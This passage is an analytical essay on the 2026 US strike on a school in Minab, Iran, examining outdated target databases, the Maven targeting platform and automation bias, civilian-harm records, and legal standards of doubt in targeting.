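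The missile is unlikely to have hit the school by missing another target. Amnesty International measured about 74 metres between the school and the nearest building hit inside the compound, which is a long way for a precision-guided missile to stray. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to an Associated Press report that Gulf News published as *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The missile therefore seems to have hit where it was aimed. Better guidance would not have helped, because the mistake was in the record of what the building was.

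### A correction in the wrong database

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in Minab and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its official entry.

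That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. When Bloomberg asked about these problems, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs both, did not directly address them and said its staff carry out thorough analysis. The Minab entry was probably not an isolated case. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old.

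It is also unclear whose job it was to correct the entry. Each target has an agency responsible for keeping its information current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that in this case it was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The same person thought the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts.

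The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, about three years after the walls went up, and probably showed the walls, the gates and the painted playground, so old imagery can't be the whole explanation. To catch the error, somebody also had to look at the picture and ask whether the building was still military. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, points out that reviewers who did not compare new photographs with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the label.

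### Warnings and the rush to start

The people planning the strike apparently never saw the 2019 note about this building, but they had a more general warning, if CNN's sources are right. Cohen reports that critical databases carried warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

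This is the most serious allegation about the commanders, and no public document confirms it. The Defense Department told CNN only that the investigation was continuing. If the allegation is true, the commanders would have known that some entries were likely to be wrong but not which ones, so they may not have known that they were about to hit a school.

Vetting is an optional step in which intelligence agencies check targets. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it also asked for vetting. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting.

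Albergotti's sources say that people review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, reviewers can have software compare satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab. The procedure is weak because someone must become suspicious before the software looks for evidence that would justify suspicion.

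The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to an article reposted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. Suppose that 50 analysts had each worked 12 hours a day for the last two days before the war. They would have had 1,200 hours, or 72 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. That is too little for a proper study of a site, but ample time to look it up on a public map. [Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings, Albergotti notes.]

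Defense One argues that Maven, the American targeting platform, let the process run faster than people could validate its steps. It infers this from Central Command's apparent failure to validate the DIA's data. But staff with plenty of time also leave old entries alone, as they had done with the Minab entry since at least 2019. CNN's reporting about "expediency" is better evidence that speed mattered.

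Even so, speed explains less in Minab than it did in Kabul. The target in Minab was a building, so it could not move before the strike. The United States had been drawing up plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades, and it chose the day of the attack together with Israel. Analysts could have corrected the entry at any time in the previous nine years, when nobody was waiting for a target.

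### Many approvals, one entry

In Minab, the staff, the legal advisers and the approving commander, usually a three-star officer, all seem to have relied on the same outdated description. A lawyer can correctly conclude that a building used by the IRGC navy is a lawful target and still leave the school on the target list because the description is out of date.

Suppose that 0.2 per cent of the sites in a target database change to civilian use each year and nobody updates the entries. After ten years, about 20 of every 1,000 entries will be wrong. If five reviewers check the entries in turn, each using different fresh evidence and independently catching half of the errors that reach them, they will miss fewer than one of the 20 on average. If all five read only the database entry, they will approve all 20.

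A person's record can go out of date in the same way. The school had once been a headquarters, and Zabet Amanullah, whom US forces killed in Takhar, had been a Taliban commander until 2001. An agency might correctly record that a man belongs to an armed group and then miss that he has left. His old entry can put him on a watch list, serve as a training example for a classifier and appear in a commander's briefing. The list, the classifier and the briefing will then agree because they all rely on the same outdated entry.

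The mistake at Minab should have been easier to catch than most mistakes about people. A building stays in one place, and anyone passing this one could have seen children going in. When a man leaves an armed group, there is no physical change, such as a new wall, for a satellite to photograph. But agencies often watch a named man for months before they kill him, while the school was one entry among thousands. Such surveillance helps only if someone uses it to question the original entry, which no one did in Takhar.

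### Did AI contribute?

Central Command says publicly that people choose the targets. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said on 11 March that AI tools help staff sift through data in seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In an article reposted by Jewish World Review, his spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, said the tools do not replace leaders or "make targeting decisions". Pentagon officials told a closed congressional briefing on 25 March that the military had used AI to manage data but not to make the final selection of targets, according to one person with knowledge of the briefing.

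Even if all of this is true, AI could still have contributed, because the person who makes the final decision may assume that the software has already checked the data.

There is a strong case that the mistake originated with people. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. The walls went up before the Pentagon began its Maven work in 2017, so the description of the site was already out of date by then.

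The Post reported that as planning got under way, Maven suggested targets, issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance, with help from Anthropic's language model Claude. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in March that Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into a "common operating picture". Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned that month that it was unclear how, and how far, the military was using such tools in Iran. It remains unclear whether Maven suggested the school or carried forward a target that people had listed years earlier.

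Albergotti also says AI would be unlikely to make this error, because a program can search far more imagery and public information than people can. It could have found the school if somebody had set it to search for one, but a program that only reads the official entry will repeat the mistake in it.

Citing Pentagon officials familiar with the inquiry, Bloomberg reported in September that some Central Command staff had expected Maven, which draws on more than 150 sources, to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded that it was not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. In October, Crust News relayed a further Bloomberg report that the inquiry blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI.

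Palantir could be right that its software did not create the error, and the inquiry could also be right that staff relied on the software too much. People let the entry go out of date, and other people may have skipped a check because they thought Maven was doing it. That would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias.

It is hard to tell how much this reliance mattered, because Bloomberg's sources did not disclose how many people expected Maven to catch old data, or whether any of them handled the Minab target. Both the officers under investigation and Maven's maker have a reason to shift blame, to the software and the data respectively. Publishing the inquiry might settle the question, particularly if it included the record of what staff saw on their screens.

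### The staff who looked for civilians

After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Pentagon expanded its efforts to prevent civilian deaths. About 200 people worked on the programme, ProPublica reports, until the Trump administration dismantled most of it in 2025. Former staff said that about 90 per cent of it was gone by the time of the Iran war. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, although the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the campaign. Bloomberg reported the same cut and said that nobody from the team had checked the Minab site before the strike.

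Former staff told ProPublica that if the programme had survived, its members would have begun months earlier to map where Iranian civilians lived and moved, and would have updated the no-strike list. It is not publicly known whether the school was on that list.

Their belief that this could have made a difference is an inference, and it comes partly from people who lost their jobs. One of them, former targeting specialist Wes Bryant, has become a prominent critic of the administration. The database entry also stayed wrong while the programme was fully staffed. Opponents of the programme had argued that the laws of war and existing procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate.

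The former staff still have the better argument, because their work would have started from different information. Someone can list the schools in Minab without opening the file on a naval base. If the school had appeared on both the no-strike list and the target list, simply comparing the two could have exposed the contradiction. Ordinary reviewers started from the target's file and had not compiled a second list to check it against.

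### The inquiry

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, and called the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that an independent inquiry, led by an officer from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it. One of CNN's sources said that both could have gone ahead at the same time.

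The officer submitted the findings to Central Command in April. The official said the command needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Meanwhile, only a handful of officers could read the interviews with those involved. That restriction may have done harm, since commanders were still using the same databases to attack Iran and could have used the information to look for other old entries.

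Cooper told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, the closest thing to an official admission. President Donald Trump had first blamed Iran, and in July he said he doubted there could be a conclusive report. Senators tried in June to block the defence secretary's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its findings, according to the Associated Press story *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026), published by Newsday. Lawmakers repeated the demand in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

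In October, Bloomberg reported that the defence secretary's advisers wanted to delay the report until after the 3 November midterm elections. It had apparently not come out by early December. The UN mission did publish its findings, calling the attack reckless and the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The White House rejected the findings.

### Is the new check independent of the old one?

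Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) describes a memo Cooper sent his forces on 26 May, in which he told them to distinguish fighters from civilians in "every target nomination". Hawkins called the memo a "general reminder" and did not link it to Minab. The published passages state the duty clearly, but everyone who approved the strike on the school could have believed they were fulfilling it.

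The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before an attack. If Maven could not do these things in February, the staff who expected it to catch old data were relying on a feature it did not have.

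The recheck is independent only if the software uses evidence that did not come from the DIA's old entry and so can contradict it, such as a business listing or a new satellite photograph. If Maven instead summarises the entry and matches it to other reports copied from it, the target gains another approval without any new evidence. Even with a new photograph, a model given the label "naval facility" may classify a walled yard as a parade ground, so the label should be withheld.

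For example, suppose the recheck catches 12 of the 20 outdated entries in the list of 1,000 targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980. Analysts then have 61 flags to investigate, of which 12 are right, a precision of 20 per cent. But a false alarm here only takes up an analyst's time. The eight outdated entries that the software missed are more dangerous. Staff may examine them less carefully than before, for the same reason that some reportedly trusted Maven in February.

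Maven also cannot correct the military's official databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes that target from one strike plan, somebody still has to change the official entry. Otherwise the correction will stay in a separate system, as the 2019 note did, and the next person to consult the database will find the school listed as a naval facility.

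## Do AI targeting tools make strikes more accurate?

Software that overlooks an outdated database entry may still make fewer mistakes than people working without it. The Kabul strike cell that killed ten civilians in 2021 did not use Maven. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, quotes a member of the Maven team who blamed the deaths on Google's resistance to military work. This person wrote that the ten "would have been alive" if AI had been applied to the drones' video feeds sooner.

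The claim that AI targeting tools make strikes more accurate is partly plausible. Software that detects people in video might have alerted the crew to the child whom nobody watching live had noticed. It would not have shown that the driver worked for an aid group or that his containers held water.

### The case for the tools

 

Analysts watching drone video can overlook people. *Point, click, destroy*, a reposted magazine article, describes a case in which American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst spotted a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him. When the military later ran the same video through Maven, the software detected him in less than a second.

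There is also far more imagery than people can look at. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate from Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. A program could search all of it for people near a target, and fatigue would not reduce its accuracy. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, told Manson (2026) that the problem with war had always been the humans: "They're materially corrupt, inefficient, and they get tired."

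Soldiers also kill their own side by mistake. One member of the Maven team witnessed such an attack in 2011 and believed that an algorithm would have recognised patterns the humans missed. He said, "The machine can't be worse than a human," a claim that could be tested by comparing error rates.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would compare strikes planned with the software to similar strikes planned without it. If units use the software mainly to find tanks in open country and leave suspected fighters in towns to human analysts, the software will have the better record because its targets were easier.

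Both groups would also need the same rules of engagement. A commander who may fire only when nearly certain that no civilians are present will probably kill fewer of them, whatever software is used. Someone independent of the attackers would also have to establish who was hit, because a unit that counts everyone it kills as an enemy will report no errors.

An army could test the software on old footage from cases in which investigators later established the facts. Two groups of analysts would review the same footage, and only one group would use the software. An army is unlikely to run this experiment on real strikes by choosing at random when to use the software.

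The testers would also have to choose what to count. Suppose a force without the software makes 100 strikes and hits the wrong target in 10. With the software it makes 500 strikes and hits the wrong target in 30. The error rate falls from 10 to 6 per cent, so the strikes are more accurate, but three times as many hit the wrong target.

### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017. Its public purpose was to search drone footage with computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images. Manson reports that Cukor and his backers intended from the start to use Maven for targeting as well. Google, an early partner, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

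The Maven Smart System, a platform that came out of the project, puts many kinds of data on one map, including detections from Maven's vision models, which appear in yellow boxes. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. A user can select a detected object, compare the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it, order a strike and watch the result. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones appear in blue. These markings are useful only if somebody has listed the sites correctly, as the Minab strike showed.

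A vision model's test score measures only one part of a targeting platform. The model might recognise every vehicle in a compound while the platform displays an old and incorrect description of the compound.

### How much faster?

The evidence that the platform saves time is strong. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run much of the work on Maven's vision models, told Manson that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding large language models raised it to 5,000.

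The best-known comparison is of staff numbers. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that developed the platform through a series of exercises. Its targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco presents this as a gain in efficiency. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it does not include the number of targets either cell got wrong.

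Army leaders hoped that units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A senior targeting officer quoted in Wikipedia's *Project Maven* estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes.

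Faster software could still make decisions more accurate if analysts spent the saved time checking. Cukor has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves about 14 minutes for analysis. If software halved the time spent gathering data, they would have more than four hours for analysis, unless the extra time went to processing more targets.

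The military attacked more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count cited by the Arms Control Association. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson cautioned that the pace of the first day was not necessarily the result of AI. But she also described a decision process in which a person used to act at six points. With the platform, computers replace the person at three of these points, and the person becomes a supervisor at a fourth. One officer said "Accept. Accept. Accept." when describing how they approved the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession.

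CSIS maintains that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be true, but its figures measure speed and staffing, not rigor or judgment. GZERO Media (2026), summarising Manson, reports that verifying or cross-checking is becoming harder as the process speeds up.

### How often is the software right?

The first models were poor. In Somalia in 2017 they labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the next year they labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. According to Kraus, more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

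By 2024 the software had improved but was still less accurate than people. In tests that Bloomberg reported that year, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. In poor conditions its accuracy could fall below 30 per cent. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), it had trouble with snow, dense foliage, decoys, and deserts where the weather can abruptly change the landscape.

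These results contradict the claim that a machine cannot be worse than a human. But a less accurate machine can still help an accurate analyst. Suppose the percentages mean that Maven finds 60 of 100 tanks and an analyst finds 84, and that their misses are unrelated. If both search all the imagery, together they find about 94. If the analyst looks only at what Maven has highlighted, they find about 50, because the analyst never sees the other 40 tanks and misses some of the 60. The real result would also depend on how often the same camouflage fools both.

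The percentages do not show how many tractors the software labelled as tanks, or how well it separates fighters from civilians, which is much harder than recognising a vehicle.

The platform's accuracy figures are old. CSIS wrote in 2026 that the platform's performance had improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gave no newer figure. Vision models in general have also improved a great deal, so the present software may well match analysts at recognising tanks. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson argues that the public needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where the military has decided not to rely on it.

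### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths from airstrikes, published a comparison of US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven was introduced there in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts needed to calculate deaths per strike.

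| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had continued to kill 0.39 civilians on average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher death toll per strike.

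The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If the shares were 9 of 64 and 32 of 153, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four with no change in the underlying risk.

The rules also changed. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the requirements for strikes there, which had been near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes or deaths per strike without any AI.

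The rules changed about eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period contains strikes under both sets of rules. It would be more informative to compare strikes before the new rules, under the new rules without Maven, and under the new rules with it. Even the earliest period would not be entirely consistent, because the Obama administration had already widened the authority to strike in 2016, according to The War Horse.

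A different problem with the "after" period is that the troops in Somalia soon stopped using the software. It examined each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered as it detected an object in one frame and lost it in the next. Kraus recounts that the operators disconnected it. The Maven team then sent someone who knew how drone analysts worked and who persuaded them to try again. Opinions began to change when, during a live raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen. Some of the 153 strikes may therefore have taken place while Maven was switched off.

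Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The analysis is good evidence that civilian deaths rose but weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. Maven could even have prevented some deaths while the looser rules added more. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

### The car at Barisha

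One strike from the same years shows how a correct detection can contribute to the deaths of apparent civilians. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the military's cameras were pointing at the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was going home with two friends after work at an olive press.

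Maven detected their vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

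By the standard of the 2024 tests, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but people judged it to be a threat during the raid. If the vehicle had been carrying armed men to defend al-Baghdadi, the same detection might have saved American lives. Better detection can discourage a strike or prompt one, depending on what the people who receive it already suspect. Spotting the shepherd gave a crew a reason to hold fire, while spotting the vehicle at Barisha gave a commander a target.

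### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped identify targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq, and the blast killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who, according to his family, was standing a few metres away.

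The military accepted that it had killed a civilian unintentionally and sent his family a condolence letter, dated 29 January 2025, that did not describe the circumstances. His brother said the family received no compensation from the United States. Airwars reports that the Defense Department admitted one civilian death in a review, while Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a repost from The Independent, describes an earlier report that found two civilian deaths "more likely than not".

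When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed, a military spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. If the second statement is true, the first means only that the investigators found no record of AI. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that they did not cover the technology used to select the target.

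The military may have hit the car it intended to hit, and killed Al-Rawi because the crew failed to see him or misjudged the blast. In that case, software that recognised the car more reliably would not have saved him, but software that detected a man standing next to it might have. In other attacks, commanders know that civilians are present and accept that they will probably die. Better recognition will not prevent those deaths, which depend on the limits that commanders set.

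### Who was killed?

Users cannot tell whether a targeting tool works unless they find out when it was wrong. After an airstrike, the attackers often see the result only from above, and the people who could identify the dead live in places that investigators cannot easily visit.

The US military had this difficulty even with trucks. In the late 1960s it began dropping acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos, in a programme called Igloo White. Computers in Thailand used the signals to estimate where convoys were, and aircraft attacked them, often at night. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged about 20,000 trucks in the dry season of 1970–71.

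The CIA discounted such claims heavily. Staff of a US Senate committee reported in 1971 that the previous year's claimed kills greatly exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. Reconnaissance flights also found too few wrecks, and airmen joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" consumed them. The comparison with the total number of trucks gave sceptics a check that did not rely on what the pilots had seen, though it is not conclusive, because North Vietnam was importing replacements and could drag wrecks away.

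There is rarely an equivalent check for people. In the leaked records of Operation Haymaker, an American campaign in Afghanistan, the military separated "jackpots", the people it was looking for and believed it had killed, from others it listed as enemies killed in action. At most 35 of the more than 200 dead were jackpots, so the share who were civilians could be anywhere from zero to about five in six.

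The records also don't show why the others died. A man killed beside a commander could have been his bodyguard, a neighbour nobody saw, or a relative whose death the military had expected and accepted. The 35 jackpots are themselves uncertain, because classifying a death as a jackpot depends on the same intelligence that selected the target. The Takhar strike would have counted as a jackpot, because the military remained convinced it had killed the right man.

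An error in the official record of a strike can go uncorrected for a year, as happened in Somalia. On 1 April 2018, US Africa Command attacked a vehicle near the town of El Buur and announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, Luul and Mariam, The Intercept (2019) reported. The military's investigation, which The Intercept later published, found that the strike had followed standard procedures. Until the admission, anyone using the official record to test a targeting tool would have counted the strike as a success.

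These omissions also make it hard to prove that a tool has reduced civilian harm. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 strikes kill civilians, and the military learns of five of them. If new software halved that number to 50, the military would learn of two or three. That drop could easily be chance, so the official record could not confirm even an improvement this large.

Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts the number of civilians killed in declared or likely US attacks in Somalia since 2007 at 91 to 167, while the United States has confirmed five. Local reports can also be wrong, and al-Shabaab, the armed group the United States is fighting there, gains from describing its dead as civilians. But according to The Nation's *Death From Above*, researchers for Amnesty International interviewed 142 people and found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes, although Africa Command had denied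 killing any civilians.

The command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in Somalia in 2025, though it had acknowledged 106 strikes there in 2026 by early December, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). The Guardian (2026) found that an attack on the town of Jamaame had killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children, and that the United States had admitted none of the deaths. But in August 2026 the Pentagon acknowledged killing more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen the year before, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

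Recording whether AI was used should be much easier than identifying the dead. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already has a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. If strike records had carried the same label, along with the software version and what it detected, the military could have told al-Rawi's family whether Maven helped select the car.

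## How sure must an attacker be, in law and in ethics?

Even if an army knew exactly how often its targeting software was wrong, it would still have to decide how much error to accept. The law of war requires attackers to check their targets and to hold back in cases of doubt. It doesn't set a percentage, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack.

### The duty to verify and the rule of doubt

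The main legal text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. They must also take constant care to spare civilians throughout the operation.

When Algeria joined the treaty in 1989, it declared that what is "feasible" depends on the circumstances and on the information and means available at the time, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, the Verdragenbank. A headquarters planning next month's attack on a building can do more to check its target than a patrol under fire, because it has satellites, analysts and time to use them, while the patrol may have two seconds and a pair of binoculars.

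Commanders who attack from a distance usually depend on intelligence services for information, but they remain responsible for assessing its reliability, as the legal researcher Natali Gbele notes in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). She cites a report on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, prepared for the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets. The duty therefore covers maintaining target databases as well as the final check before launch.

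If attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires them to consider that person a civilian. If they doubt whether a house, school or other normally civilian object is in military use, Article 52 requires them to presume that it is not.

The difference between "consider" and "presume" is deliberate. In *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023), on West Point's Articles of War blog, the law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts explain that the drafters took "presumed" out of the article on persons. The drafters wanted to avoid confusion with the treaty's rule that certain captured people are presumed to be prisoners of war until a tribunal decides. They also wanted a rule that soldiers could easily understand.

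More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. They are still subject to customary law, the rules that states generally follow out of a sense of legal obligation. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026), a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, considers the treaty's bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects, and its duty of constant care, binding on all three. According to *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026), the United States accepts the general duty to take precautions as customary law.

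The rule of doubt is more contested. The United States has accepted the same wording for objects in a treaty on mines and booby traps, and its government told the Senate in 1997 that the rule was already customary law for all weapons. The law professor Michael Schmitt recounts this in Articles of War's *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023), along with the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2004 treatment of the rule for persons as custom. Nasu and Watts call the matter unsettled. According to Articles of War's *Redefining Doubt*, the legal scholar Adil Haque argued that the rule may not have been custom in the past but is now widely accepted.

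### The 2023 revision of the US manual

The 2015 first edition of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. It argued that such a presumption would demand unrealistic certainty in combat and encourage enemies to hide among civilians. It still prohibited attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations".

In July 2023, after pressure from members of Congress, the department reversed its position. Commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates that they are lawful targets. A footnote states that this presumption does not bring courtroom rules of evidence into combat. The revision also added a section on feasible precautions for verifying targets (*Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, Articles of War, 2023).

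Commanders may attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to limit harm to civilians. The Department of Defense said the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance". Kumar still cited the 2023 text as the department's guidance in April 2026.

Nasu and Watts object that the new presumption goes further than the treaty, because it applies even when nobody has any doubt. Brian Cox, a former military lawyer, raises a more practical objection in Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*. He points out that almost every targeting decision involves some doubt, and that a lawyer cannot usefully tell a commander to presume a target is a civilian without saying how much certainty would overcome the presumption. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and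 former military lawyer, also thinks this omission undermines the presumption.

Cox and Corn have identified a real gap in the manual. It clearly protects a man about whom the military knows nothing, but its protection is less clear when there is weak evidence against him. Changing SIM cards every month "indicates" that a man is a fighter in the sense that it makes this more likely, even where fighters are so rare that he is still almost certainly a civilian. An officer who did not know how rare fighters were could sincerely believe that the SIM changes had overcome the presumption.

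### How much doubt is too much?

Courts and governments have described the certainty required of an attacker in several ways. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) proposes assessing the whole situation instead of applying a single threshold.

| Standard | Where it appears | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable belief | The Yugoslavia tribunal's Galić judgment of 2003 | Do not attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe that he is a combatant |
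| Substantial doubt | The United Kingdom's military manual | Treat a person as a civilian if there is substantial doubt |
| Reasonable certainty | US rules of engagement for Iraq | Be reasonably certain that the target is lawful |
| Near certainty | US policy on counterterrorism strikes | Be nearly certain, a stricter test than reasonable certainty |
| Sliding scale | Schmitt and Schauss | Weigh the value of the target against the harm a mistake would do |

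None of these phrases comes with a percentage. People usually describe near certainty as a policy stricter than the law required. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* argues instead that the law itself may require something close to near certainty away from active war zones.

Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross partly supports the argument. The certainty it requires depends on what an attacker can reasonably achieve, given the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm a wrong decision would do. A drone crew that can watch a man for a week, with none of its own soldiers at risk, can find out much more than a patrol under fire.

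Under Schmitt's version of the sliding scale, an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. The attacker must first discount that value for the chances that the target has been misidentified, that the weapon will fail, and that success will bring no military benefit. Schmitt and Schauss express their approach in formulas but warn against applying them mechanically, and they do not say how much uncertainty is too much.

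A much simpler formula than theirs shows the appeal of the scale and its danger. Let p be the probability that a man is a fighter, V the value of killing him if he is, H the harm of killing him if he is not, and s the chance that the attack works and makes a difference. The expected gain exceeds the expected harm when:

p × s × V > (1 − p) × H

Suppose s is 0.4. If V and H are equal, p must be above 71 per cent. For a junior fighter whose death is worth a tenth of H, p must be above 96 per cent, so a list that was 90 per cent accurate would not be good enough. For a commander whose death is worth ten times H, p need only be above 20 per cent, so the formula would allow an attack on a man who was nearly four times as likely to be a civilian as the commander.

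Schmitt could reply that no reasonable attacker would go ahead at such odds, but something other than the weighing must rule it out. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), Haque argued that balancing alone is not enough, and that soldiers must at least reasonably believe that a person is a combatant, however much they would gain from killing him. This seems right, because a civilian does not lose protection by resembling someone important.

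### Would a number help?

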